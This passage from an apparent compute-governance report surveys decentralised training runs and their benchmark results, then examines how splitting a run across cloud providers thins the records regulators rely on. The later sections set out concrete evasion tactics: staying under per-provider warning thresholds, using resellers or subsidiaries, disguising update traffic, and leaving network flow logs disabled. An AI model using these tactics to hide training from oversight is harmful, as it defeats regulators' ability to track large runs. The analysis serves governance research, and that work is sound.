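Changes in membership also delayed training. A new machine joined every few days, and the others usually paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the current weights. Training could continue if one machine dropped out, but when four of twelve dropped out together, it became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy.

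The finished model was usable but not impressive for its size. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's older LLaMA models, trained conventionally on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% and both LLaMA models did better. The models had different training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of splitting the run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, judged the model somewhat more favourably in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), estimating from the developers' own test results that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a smaller model from the same period that took a similar amount of computation.

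Nous Research, another start-up, used approved participants on its Psyche network to train a larger model called Consilience. It has 40 billion parameters, and the version from the first run was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of web text and code over ordinary internet links. The machines exchanged sparse updates at every step, with a form of error feedback. By the 6 × parameters × tokens formula, the run took nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested the model for *Covenant-72B*, their report on a rival model, and it scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%. They describe the project as ongoing, and a later version might do better, but this result gives no sign that the extra computation helped.

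### Open contribution

#### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect made its next model by using reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Anyone with suitable hardware could contribute, but only by generating answers to mathematics and programming problems. A trusted central cluster used those answers to update the weights. The experiments took two weeks, and Epoch AI puts the number of machines at more than 800.

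In each round, the central cluster sent out 62 gigabytes of weights through a network of relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbps. In the main run, the outside machines then took about 29 minutes to return enough valid answers for the next update. The central cluster spent about 21 minutes on each update. Because these stages overlapped, its GPUs were rarely idle. The outside machines, run by strangers, did about 4.5 times as many operations as the central cluster, where Prime Intellect updated the model.

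The gains were small. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for the original QwQ-32B, and 67.8 on a programming test, compared with 66.1. It became slightly worse at following instructions. It also failed to learn to keep its reasoning within a length set by the user, which was one of the run's goals. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement.

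Prime Intellect then returned to centralised training for INTELLECT-3, a larger reinforcement-learning project released in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects the project's success to prepare the way for larger decentralised runs. The return to a central cluster could equally mean that a company with access to one good cluster prefers to use it, even when it has already built software for decentralised training.

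#### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI's run was much larger, training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest pretraining run of its kind. Covenant AI recruited participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing computing power. Participants didn't need approval in advance, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which ruled out home computers. Many presumably rented their GPUs from a cloud provider.

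In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, using at most 500 Mbps to download and 110 Mbps to upload. Their processors were computing about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1 had taken around eight minutes per exchange with a model one-seventh the size. The improvement came mainly from SparseLoCo, which made each update more than 146 times smaller.

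On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system accepted 16.9 of those updates, with a maximum of 20. Each participant processed about 12 million tokens per round, so the accepted updates covered about 200 million. At that rate, the run's 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days without interruptions.

At least 70 different participant IDs contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as the minimum number of participants, because an ID can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can register several IDs, so the true number could be higher or lower than 70.

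#### The Pluralis runs

Pluralis Research has tried to make training possible on consumer GPUs by using pipeline parallelism between machines and compressing the data they exchange. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) describes its first public run, Node0-7.5B, which used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, some on links as slow as 80 Mbps. Machines dropped out so often that in some exchanges a machine could reach only 10% of its peers. The run covered 36.6 billion tokens, less than 4% of what INTELLECT-1 had processed.

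In *AGORA*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report that the next run, Pluralis-8B, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Contributors supplied 330 machines, most with consumer GPUs, and the team added what it calls a small set of its own. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing capacity, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster, and the model's final loss was close to that of a conventional reference run.

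Accounts of this run differ. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* dates it to May 2026 and gives a total of 531.8 billion tokens. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, places it in June and describes "thousands" of GPUs. The company's technical paper is better evidence for the number of machines, and the article may have confused the run with Node0.

Counting machines also gives a misleading idea of who did the work, because a few data-centre GPUs can easily provide more computing capacity than many consumer ones. At one moment during the run, Pluralis' public dashboard showed that the company operated 92% of the capacity and outside contributors only 8%, though the shares may have changed over the 40 days. Pluralis may not have owned all the machines it operated. It says that its runs include machines from major cloud providers and GPU marketplaces,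 so one organiser may have done much of the training of Pluralis-8B on machines rented from one or more providers.

Pluralis completed a shorter run in September 2026, training a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens. The run was mainly a test of new software that lets machines pass data directly to one another. In the earlier runs, that data went through central coordinating programs.

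### How much control the organisers kept

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of central control. Algorithmic centralisation means all the model's updates pass through one server. Operational centralisation means somebody assigns the work, monitors the machines and manages resources. They concluded in 2025 that no training system had yet eliminated both. That still seems true of the runs described here, although each organiser gave up different parts of that control.

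INTELLECT-1 clearly had a central coordinating entity, Prime Intellect, although Kryś and colleagues use it as the example of decentralised training in their grid. There was little algorithmic centralisation, because the machines averaged their updates directly with each other. But Prime Intellect wrote the software, chose the model and the data, changed the mixture of data for the last fifth of training, and decided when to return to a saved copy. After the split run finished, it worked with the company Arcee AI to fine-tune the model and merge different versions of it.

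INTELLECT-2 was more open to strangers but more centralised in both senses. Only the trusted cluster could change the weights, and a central program found new machines, invited them to join, and gave them tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged that relying on this program was a limitation and planned to replace it with direct coordination between machines.

Covenant-72B came closer to doing without a central server. Each participant downloaded the selected updates and calculated the new weights for itself. A validator program still selected the updates, by testing whether they improved the model. The team also made decisions during the run that every participant had to apply. When fewer participants joined than expected, it held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to lengthen the schedule. Later, when progress stalled, it cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

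In Pluralis-8B, a program called the Authorizer admitted machines, checked that they were running the right software, and assigned them layers. Avraham and colleagues emphasise that no single party holds the full weights. This is plausible for an outside contributor, whose machine held only one of the model's seven parts, but less so for Pluralis, which hosted the services that saved copies of the model and, at least at one point, operated most of the machines.

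All four runs used contributed machines and had a central coordinator, so none of them fits Kryś and colleagues' definition of decentralised training. Open entry meant only that the organiser didn't vet the machines' owners. In each case an identifiable company, with investors and bank accounts, supplied the code and collected the weights. By 2025, according to Kryś and colleagues, the most prominent start-ups had raised about $145 million in venture capital, including $50 million for Nous Research and $20 million for Prime Intellect. These companies wanted publicity, but an organiser who wanted to stay hidden could use much of the same software without announcing it.

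### Which claims outsiders have checked

Most of what is known about these runs comes from the people who organised them. Where they have released the weights, others can at least test the model. Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on several models under the same conditions, so their results are easier to compare than the developers' own. The last two rows show conventional models, and the sizes are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

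| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

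The tests by Lidin and colleagues are an outside check on INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, though by a competitor. INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower in these tests than the one its developers reported because the developers showed the model five worked examples before each question, while Lidin and colleagues showed it none.

Covenant-72B's scores come from its developers, but anyone can repeat the tests. The scores suggest that an open run can produce a model about as good as conventional ones of similar size. But those conventional models are old. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and better training data have become available since. Lidin and colleagues concede that the comparison is uncontrolled because the data and methods differ. The results were also more mixed after they fine-tuned the model for conversation. It scored 63.9% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 79.0% for the chat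 version of K2, but did better than K2 on harder problems.

An outside test has cast doubt on Prime Intellect's results for INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues cite work by Hochlehnert and colleagues in which the model seemed to perform worse than the one it started from. Kryś and colleagues don't know whether decentralised training was the cause, because Hochlehnert and colleagues also found problems with reinforcement-learning results more generally. Prime Intellect reported gains of only a point or two on most tests, so a small change in testing method could erase them.

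Other claims rest entirely on the developers' word. China Mobile and Zero Gravity Labs, a blockchain company, claimed in 2025 that their method, DiLoCoX, could train a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbps links 357 times faster than conventional synchronisation. That comparison is contrived in the same way as Google's twentyfold figure. Pluralis itself compared Pluralis-8B with a conventional run. Only OpenAI and its suppliers can confirm how many sites were used to train GPT-4.5.

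Even a thorough test of a model's weights can't establish who trained it or where, because a run on one cluster and a run on 14 machines in five countries could produce equally good models. Outsiders depend mostly on organisers' figures for the number of owners, their locations and their shares of the work, and organisers have an interest in making participation look broad. Pluralis-8B, for example, had 330 outside contributor machines, but at one point a single company operated 92% of the run's computing capacity.

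## How large a split run can be

Training runs on machines with many owners have been far smaller than those behind the leading models. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That was roughly a thousand times less than the largest models of the time, such as Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies that link their own large data centres are not limited to these smaller runs. Splitting a run therefore complicates tracing both for small and medium models, which a start-up can train on scattered machines, and for the largest, which only a few companies can afford wherever they put the hardware.

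### Whether internet runs can catch up

According to Epoch AI, the largest internet runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while the largest conventional runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because organisers would struggle to gather enough machines. It expects bandwidth to be less of a problem.

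Its bandwidth argument starts from INTELLECT-1, whose participants exchanged complete updates at 8 bits per number. Sending only a quarter of the entries, at 4 bits each, would make each update eight times smaller, so the same links could serve a model eight times as large. Organisers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model, so the run would take 8 × 8 = 64 times as much computation. Exchanging updates while the processors keep working could allow the model to be twice as large again, which would quadruple the computation.

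Together these changes would allow a model of 160 billion parameters and a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only 3% of Grok 4's computation. A run as large as Grok 4's would need further savings, and Epoch AI acknowledges that many of the methods are untested at scale or in combination. But more compression is probably possible. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B's participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries, at 2 bits each.

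### How many machines an organiser could gather

Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI processors was equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. The largest data centres had about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. Much of the rest may be idle at times, but an organiser would have to persuade or pay its owners to lend it. Epoch AI used two earlier networks to estimate how much they might lend.

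Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, for use in drug research. At its peak, its machines together performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation.

This estimate is generous because it assumes that the peak lasts for 100 days at full utilisation. At 30% utilisation, the rate Epoch AI assumes for data centres, the total falls to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the main Apertus run. Folding@home's volunteers could also work on separate simulations without exchanging updates, and people who donate computing time to medical research may not donate it to train a company's language model.

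The Bitcoin estimate compares costs. Bitcoin's machines were making about 943 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second at the puzzles that secure the currency. A mining company put the cost of each 10¹⁸ guesses per second at $30 million, so the whole network would have cost about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. That would pay for roughly one gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train a language model, so the estimate shows only how much strangers will invest when a network pays them. A training network would need a comparable source of income to attract as much investment.

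Epoch AI concludes that the largest training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times and that, with longer runs, total computation could grow 50 to 5,000 times. The lower end depends on an uncertain starting point. Epoch AI puts Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and Folding@home's peak was less than three times that. But the updates accepted for Covenant-72B covered about 200 million tokens per 21-minute round, which implies about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and Folding@home's peak was about 35 times that.

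Epoch AI's own figures imply that the rapid growth could last less than three years, not the three to six years it suggests. At 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. By the end of the longer period, the largest conventional runs, growing fivefold a year, would be close to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still about 16 times larger than an internet run at the Bitcoin-based limit. The correction therefore strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that internet runs won't catch up this decade.

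### Runs since the estimate

If internet runs had kept growing 20-fold a year, one would have reached about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by October 2026. The published runs fall well short. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI wrote, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Pluralis-8B used almost 20 times less compute than that. Organisers may have larger runs in progress, but there is no public sign that the earlier growth has continued.

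A split run can produce a model with many parameters while using little compute. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a 100-billion-parameter model from the company Macrocosmos as the product of the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet. Macrocosmos trained it on only 1.1 billion tokens and stopped after about two days because of the cost. By the 6 × parameters × tokens formula, the run used 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1% of the compute used to train INTELLECT-1. A model of this size usually needs about 2 trillion tokens, which would have taken seven years at the run's speed of 9,000 tokens per second.

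For Orion-100B, Macrocosmos used 48 Nvidia A100 GPUs from multiple providers, in five American data centres, and divided the model's layers among them. This is a rare public example of one organiser using several providers for a single run, though the run was very small.

The 107-billion-parameter DiLoCoX test was also a demonstration. 0G, the blockchain company that helped develop the method, says the test ran for 4,000 steps and used software to simulate the 1 Gbps links.

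| Run or estimate | Size (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 times smaller |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times smaller |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6.0 × 10²² | 8,300 times smaller |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times smaller |
| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25 times smaller |
| AI site for the cost of Bitcoin's hardware | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 times larger |

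### Companies that link their own data centres

A company with enough money can avoid most of these limits by building fast links between large sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Few single locations could supply that much power. A ring of fibre-optic cable 4,800 kilometres long joins the sites, which together hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilisation, the GPUs could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, in 100 days.

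The sites use ordinary data parallelism, so they must exchange gradients at every step:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.
2. Batches of 1.1 billion tokens give about 1.8 million steps, or 4.8 seconds of computing per step.
3. Epoch AI allows the exchange to add at most 5% to the training time, or about 0.25 seconds per step.
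4. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link carrying 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second needs 0.19 seconds to send them.
5. Light takes about 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the cable, so the exchange takes about 0.22 seconds in total.

Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But the network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the GPU racks. The run would also avoid DiLoCo's quality penalty.

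The result depends heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI's earlier *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data begins to limit runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP unless batches grow rapidly. The 10-gigawatt run is more than twice that size, and its batches are 17 times as large as the largest used for DeepSeek v3, a leading Chinese model. With DeepSeek's batch size, each step would take only about 0.27 seconds to compute, and the same exchange could add 80% to the training time.

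Companies may still prefer a single campus, which is easier to run and can support future training methods that need more communication. Splitting a run across sites also requires several sets of permits and adds equipment that can fail. But American grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests for connections above 200 megawatts, and utilities often hesitate to commit so much power to one customer. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, but to combine several sites for projects above 10 gigawatts.

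### Whether a few owners make tracking easy

If only a few companies can build such sites, governments may not need to find scattered runs one by one. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article of March 2025, reports this argument from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power. It has five premises:

1. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing capacity to train the leading models, even across several sites.
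2. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips go.
3. Companies that rent out machines know which customers use a lot of capacity, and could share information to catch a customer who splits a run.
4. Large data centres, and the fibre construction needed to join smaller ones, are too conspicuous to hide.
5. Future models will need even more computation, which will make the necessary hardware easier to track.

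The cost of the 10-gigawatt project supports the claim that few companies can own the hardware for the largest runs. Many companies and some individuals could afford a smaller run such as Covenant-72B, which had an average of 24.4 active participants. Each participant needed at least one machine with eight B200 GPUs, which Cruz says rents for about $50 an hour. At that price, the machines would cost about $2.3 million over 80 days. Even for a large run, a short list of hardware owners shows only where the run might be, because the organiser may be an owner's customer, as OpenAI was for GPT-4.5.

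Chip purchases show how much capacity a company has, but a company no longer needs to make a large new purchase before a run. Douillard presents Decoupled DiLoCo as a way to use spare capacity wherever it is and to combine chips of different generations. A company could therefore assemble a run from hardware it bought years earlier for other purposes. Consumer GPUs are even harder to track through purchases, but they add little capacity. The speed and efficiency that Avraham and colleagues report imply that the machines training Pluralis-8B had a combined peak of about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about the same as 18 B200s.

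A provider can recognise a customer who rents a large cluster from it, but catching a customer who splits a run across several providers depends on information sharing, which Transformer describes only as a possibility. Orion-100B shows that splitting a run this way is practical, at least on a small scale. None of its providers could have supplied more than 48 GPUs for the run, and an order of that size would hardly stand out.

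Recent work most clearly weakens the claim about fibre. Douillard describes the 2–5 Gbps used in Google's four-region test as achievable with existing connections between data centres. The same approach could greatly reduce construction for much larger runs. If the sites in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example sent each parameter once every 24 steps, at 4 bits, each site would need to upload about 2.5 × 10¹² bits per second. A single pair of fibres in Epoch AI's design can carry 20 times that. Nobody has tested whether a 72-trillion-parameter model would train well this way, but if it would, the organiser might be able to lease the links instead of digging new trenches.

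The sites themselves would be harder to hide. With 23 sites, each would use over 400 megawatts on average and hold about 160,000 GPUs. Epoch AI briefly considers dividing the work among more than 1,000 sites of about 10 megawatts each, but sees little benefit in such small data centres, "except perhaps for concealing them". The buyer would still have to obtain 3.7 million GPUs.

Rising computation may keep the list of owners short for the leading models, but models of a given quality become cheaper to train. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* judged that people would have been pleased to use a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it was old-fashioned by 2026. A rule aimed only at the largest runs may therefore miss models that would have counted as leading a few years earlier. Whether that matters depends on which abilities the rule is meant to control.

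Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning, which is easier to split across machines, could weaken the whole argument. INTELLECT-2's small gains are too little evidence to predict how much of a leading model's training could move to scattered machines.

### Where the estimates are weakest

Predictions about very large internet runs assume far more replicas than anyone has tested. Epoch AI estimates that a run with eight replicas needs 1.5 times as much computation as a run with one to get the same result. If the same factor applies to each further eightfold increase, a run with 10,000 replicas needs about six times as much.

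Recent experiments have used far more than eight replicas. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) used up to 128 and substantially reduced the penalty for using more replicas by changing how they combine their updates. But its tests with many replicas used models of at most about 500 million parameters. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 to 96 replicas and found that a different inner optimiser cut the loss of quality by up to 6% at 96. As in Google's tests, adding replicas still made the model worse, though less so at larger scale.

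Batch size also limits the number of replicas. Each Covenant-72B participant processed about 393,000 tokens per step. Ten thousand such participants would process 3.9 billion, more than three times the batch that Epoch AI considers useful even for its 10-gigawatt run. Giving each replica fewer tokens would reduce the total but make each replica's gradients noisier.

Evidence on larger models is also limited. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the Bitcoin-based limit, would have about 5 trillion parameters under the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. That is about 500 times the size of the largest model in Google's controlled comparisons.

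The 5-trillion-parameter model would also need 100 trillion tokens, compared with the 30 trillion or more that Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the value of a dataset approaches a ceiling as it is repeated. Conventional runs face the same shortage of text. Organisers of either kind of run can generate artificial text, but extra machines alone won't solve the shortage.

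Unreliable machines may be the hardest problem to judge from laboratory tests. The real experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* used only thousands of chips. The paper's simulations assume each chip fails once a year, so a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the simulated system used 88% of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed hardware and continue.

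The assumed failure rate is high for a data centre but low for contributed machines. Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per GPU every six years. In the Pluralis-8B run, each contributed machine left about once every 22 days at best. At that rate, an organiser with 10,000 contributed machines would lose about 450 a day and have to replace them. In smaller tests, the Pluralis team found that training began to suffer when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in an exchange.

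## What splitting takes away from each provider's records

A provider that hosts a whole training run has the customer's details, the bills for the whole run, and a continuous record of what the machines did. If the organiser divides the run among several providers, each has less information about it, even if nobody lies or destroys records. Dilution of records is the difference between what a provider could establish from its records if it hosted the whole run and what it can establish when it hosts only part. The comparison holds constant the total computation, the kinds of records that providers keep, and what customers tell them.

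Splitting a run causes four separate losses:

1. Each provider sees only its own share of the computation.
2. Its records don't show that this share belongs to a larger run.
3. The accounts may be in several names, including those of resellers and volunteers.
4. Records expire at different times, and some machines leave long before the run ends.

### Other reasons for thin records

An investigator can also have too little information because someone deleted records, a customer gave a false identity, or the run was small. The simplest way to distinguish these cases from dilution is to ask what the investigator would learn by combining every provider's records.

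| Cause | State of the records | What all of them together would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Accurate but scattered | The run's full size, and often the organiser |
| Deletion | Partly missing | Less than the full size |
| False identity | Right about the machines, wrong about the customer | The full size, under the wrong name |
| A smaller run | Accurate and complete | A smaller total, because less computation took place |

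Deletion and false identity can happen with a single provider. Heim and colleagues note that some websites already claim to use AI to produce convincing photographs of fake identity cards, and that the same technology could produce fake business documents. Splitting a run gives an organiser more places to use such documents, but doesn't make them more convincing.

Dilution is different from efficiency, though people may confuse them because both reduce the computation each provider records. A developer who finds a better training method may need only half the computation, and then the low total on the bill is correct. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how organisers can use computing power but doesn't reduce how much they need. It probably increases the amount needed, because extra replicas make training less efficient.

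### A share of the computation

A hypothetical training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 12,000 Nvidia H100 processors for 90 days, based on scaling down Heim and colleagues' estimate for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If eight providers host equal shares, each supplies 1,500 processors and has records of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An order for 1,500 processors is still large, but much less unusual than one for 12,000.

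Shares are often unequal, so the largest share matters more than the number of providers. If one provider hosts 65% of the run and seven others host 5% each, the first provider's records cover 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Pluralis had operated 92% of the capacity throughout the Pluralis-8B run, as it did at one point, records of its machines alone would have come within 10% of the run's total compute.

Ansari cites a scenario modelled by the research organisation RAND in which a developer hides the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Dividing a leading model's run so finely would be much harder. Heim and colleagues argue that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer trying to stay below a threshold set just above current models would need more than ten providers. For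 a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and a threshold of 10²⁶, each would have to supply nearly 60,000 H100s for three months, which few companies can do.

The organiser could instead use the providers one after another, moving a saved copy of the model from each to the next. Each of the eight would then supply all 12,000 processors, but for only about 11 days. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate the rate of computation as well as the total, because a high rate can reveal this kind of splitting. The rate helps less if all eight providers work at the same time, since each then sees an eighth of the speed as well as an eighth of the total.

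Even with every provider's share of the computation, an investigator may get the size of the run wrong. Covenant-72B's system rejected almost a third of the updates that participants submitted. If the participants did similar amounts of work, adding up all their computation would give a total about 44% higher than the amount that went into the model.

### The missing context

A provider can work out which machines within one cluster belong to the same job, because it knows which machines its network connects and can measure the traffic between them. It doesn't have this information about its competitors' machines. Ansari calls this incompleteness the main limitation of providers' usage data, which cover neither other providers nor machines that organisers own themselves.

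A provider should still be able to tell that its customer is training a model, because each DiLoCo replica works internally like a small conventional run and should show the usual signs in power use and processor activity. Ansari states that workload classification becomes less accurate when a run is split across providers and cites Kryś and colleagues, but their main text reports no test of this. The more obvious problem is that, even with a correct classification, the provider learns only that 1,500 processors are training something, not whether 10,500 others are training the same model.

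Asking customers what they are doing may not help either. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare the purpose of a large job and that the provider compare the declaration with measured use. An organiser could tell each of eight providers that it was training a model with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each provider's measurements would match the declaration.

Someone who knew how many parameters and tokens a job used might notice something odd. Under the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model with about 400 billion parameters, trained on about 8 trillion tokens. Each of the eight replicas would have all 400 billion parameters but process only a trillion tokens, or 2.5 per parameter. That would be a strange way to spend tens of millions of dollars on a standalone training run. But providers don't normally know a customer's parameter or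 token counts.

Traffic into and out of a cluster is easier for a provider to observe, and a training run at one site should produce little of it. Heim and colleagues report that providers already meter this traffic, sometimes for billing. In the INTELLECT-1 run, each machine sent roughly 10 to 20 gigabytes at every exchange. A provider could mistake such transfers for a customer copying saved versions of its model to storage elsewhere. According to Kryś and colleagues, an organiser could also delay an exchange by several training steps to disguise the pattern of exchanges.

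### One organiser under several names

An organiser's identity can become hard to find even if it never gives a false name. For example, it might rent from one cloud through a subsidiary, from another through an employee's account, and from a third through a reseller, while a volunteer rents machines from a fourth. All four clouds could have accurate customer records, each under a different name.

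A provider can look for links between accounts on its own system. For example, two accounts that share a payment card are probably related. If the accounts are with different providers, someone has to combine the providers' customer data to see the match. Heim and colleagues list reliably linking cloud accounts to people and companies as a problem that still needs work, partly because of split runs.

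Smaller accounts may also get less scrutiny. Heim and colleagues recommend thorough identity checks for the few customers who could train a leading model, which keeps the burden on other customers low. The organiser of a split run can look like one of these other customers to every provider. If one provider asks difficult questions, the organiser can try another. Ansari points out that a customer whom one provider turns away can spread its work over others or move it to another country.

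A lower threshold for checks would catch some split runs but not all. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers keep a running total of each customer's processor-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP and the warning came at 20% of it, every provider in the eight-way split would receive a warning. If the same run were split into 11 equal shares, no provider would. Lowering the warning level further would catch the 11-way split too, but it would also flag many more customers with no connection to any large run.

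### How long the records last

Providers keep different records for very different periods. Google Cloud, which rents out computing services, stores a customer's administrative and login logs for 400 days, and the customer can't change this. It stores most other logs for 30 days unless the customer changes the period.

AWS, Amazon's equivalent business, gives customers a standard 90-day history of administrative events, such as the creation or deletion of a rented machine (*Working with CloudTrail event history*). Customers who want a longer record have to set one up. Each search of the standard history covers one account in one geographical region, so an organiser with several accounts in several regions leaves a scattered history even within AWS. If a run lasts longer than 90 days, the entry for a machine's creation can expire while the machine is still training. The history would then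 show when the customer deleted the machine but not when the work began.

Network logs would be especially useful for finding the other sites in a split run, but they are less dependable. Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* describes logs of which internet addresses communicated and when, including traffic with other companies' networks. Google keeps these logs for 30 days by default. They are approximate because Google samples the traffic and estimates the rest, but busier connections are more likely to be sampled, so a multi-gigabyte exchange of updates would probably appear. However, the logs are off by default for each new section of a customer's network, according to Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Flow Logs*, so an organiser can avoid creating them by leaving that setting unchanged.

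| Record | How long it lasts | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: administrative and login logs | 400 days | Nothing |
| Google Cloud: most other logs | 30 days | The period, and which entries to store |
| Google Cloud: network flow logs | 30 days | The period, the level of detail, and whether they exist at all |
| AWS: administrative event history | 90 days | Nothing, but can keep a separate, longer record |

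These periods apply to logs in the customer's own account. Google and Amazon may keep internal records for longer. Heim and colleagues found that providers generally keep customer and usage records for as long as the law or their own business requires, rather than for a fixed number of days. Providers must legally keep financial records, so bills will probably outlast detailed logs. Bills would help an investigator find the customer's name and the hours of use, but would be much less help in finding out what the machines were doing or which other machines they contacted.

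Splitting a run makes log expiry a bigger problem because the shortest retention period determines how long a complete set of records exists. Machines that leave the run early make the gaps larger. In a hypothetical 90-day run, one provider hosts the first 45 days and another hosts the rest. The table shows which daily logs would survive if both providers used the same retention period.

| When the investigator asks | 30-day logs | 90-day logs | 400-day logs |
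|---|---|---|---|
| On the day the run ends | Last 30 days of the second provider's part | All | All |
| 30 days later | None | Last 15 days of the first provider's part, all of the second's | All |
| 90 days later | None | None | All |

If providers keep logs for 30 days, the first provider's logs from the run are gone by the time it ends. Real runs can have far more changes than this, and Pluralis-8B had hundreds of arrivals and departures. Billing records should contain some trace of even brief participation, because providers charge for on-demand machines in units ranging from seconds to hours, according to Heim and colleagues. But an investigator has to know which provider to ask. Kryś and colleagues describe networks in which a replacement machine gets its instructions from other participants, without central approval, so there may be no central list of the machines that took part.

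Finding providers one at a time makes the delay worse. Suppose each takes 30 days to answer, and its records point to only one other provider. Getting answers from all eight would take 240 days, and every 90-day log would have expired before the fourth answer arrived. An investigator who knew all eight names at the start could ask them all to preserve their records on the same day.

### A run divided among eight providers

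In the hypothetical run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each of the eight providers has records of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An investigator who obtains records from three of them can prove only 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 37.5% of the total. Even that requires evidence that the three jobs belonged to the same run, and measurements of actual training rather than reserved hours.

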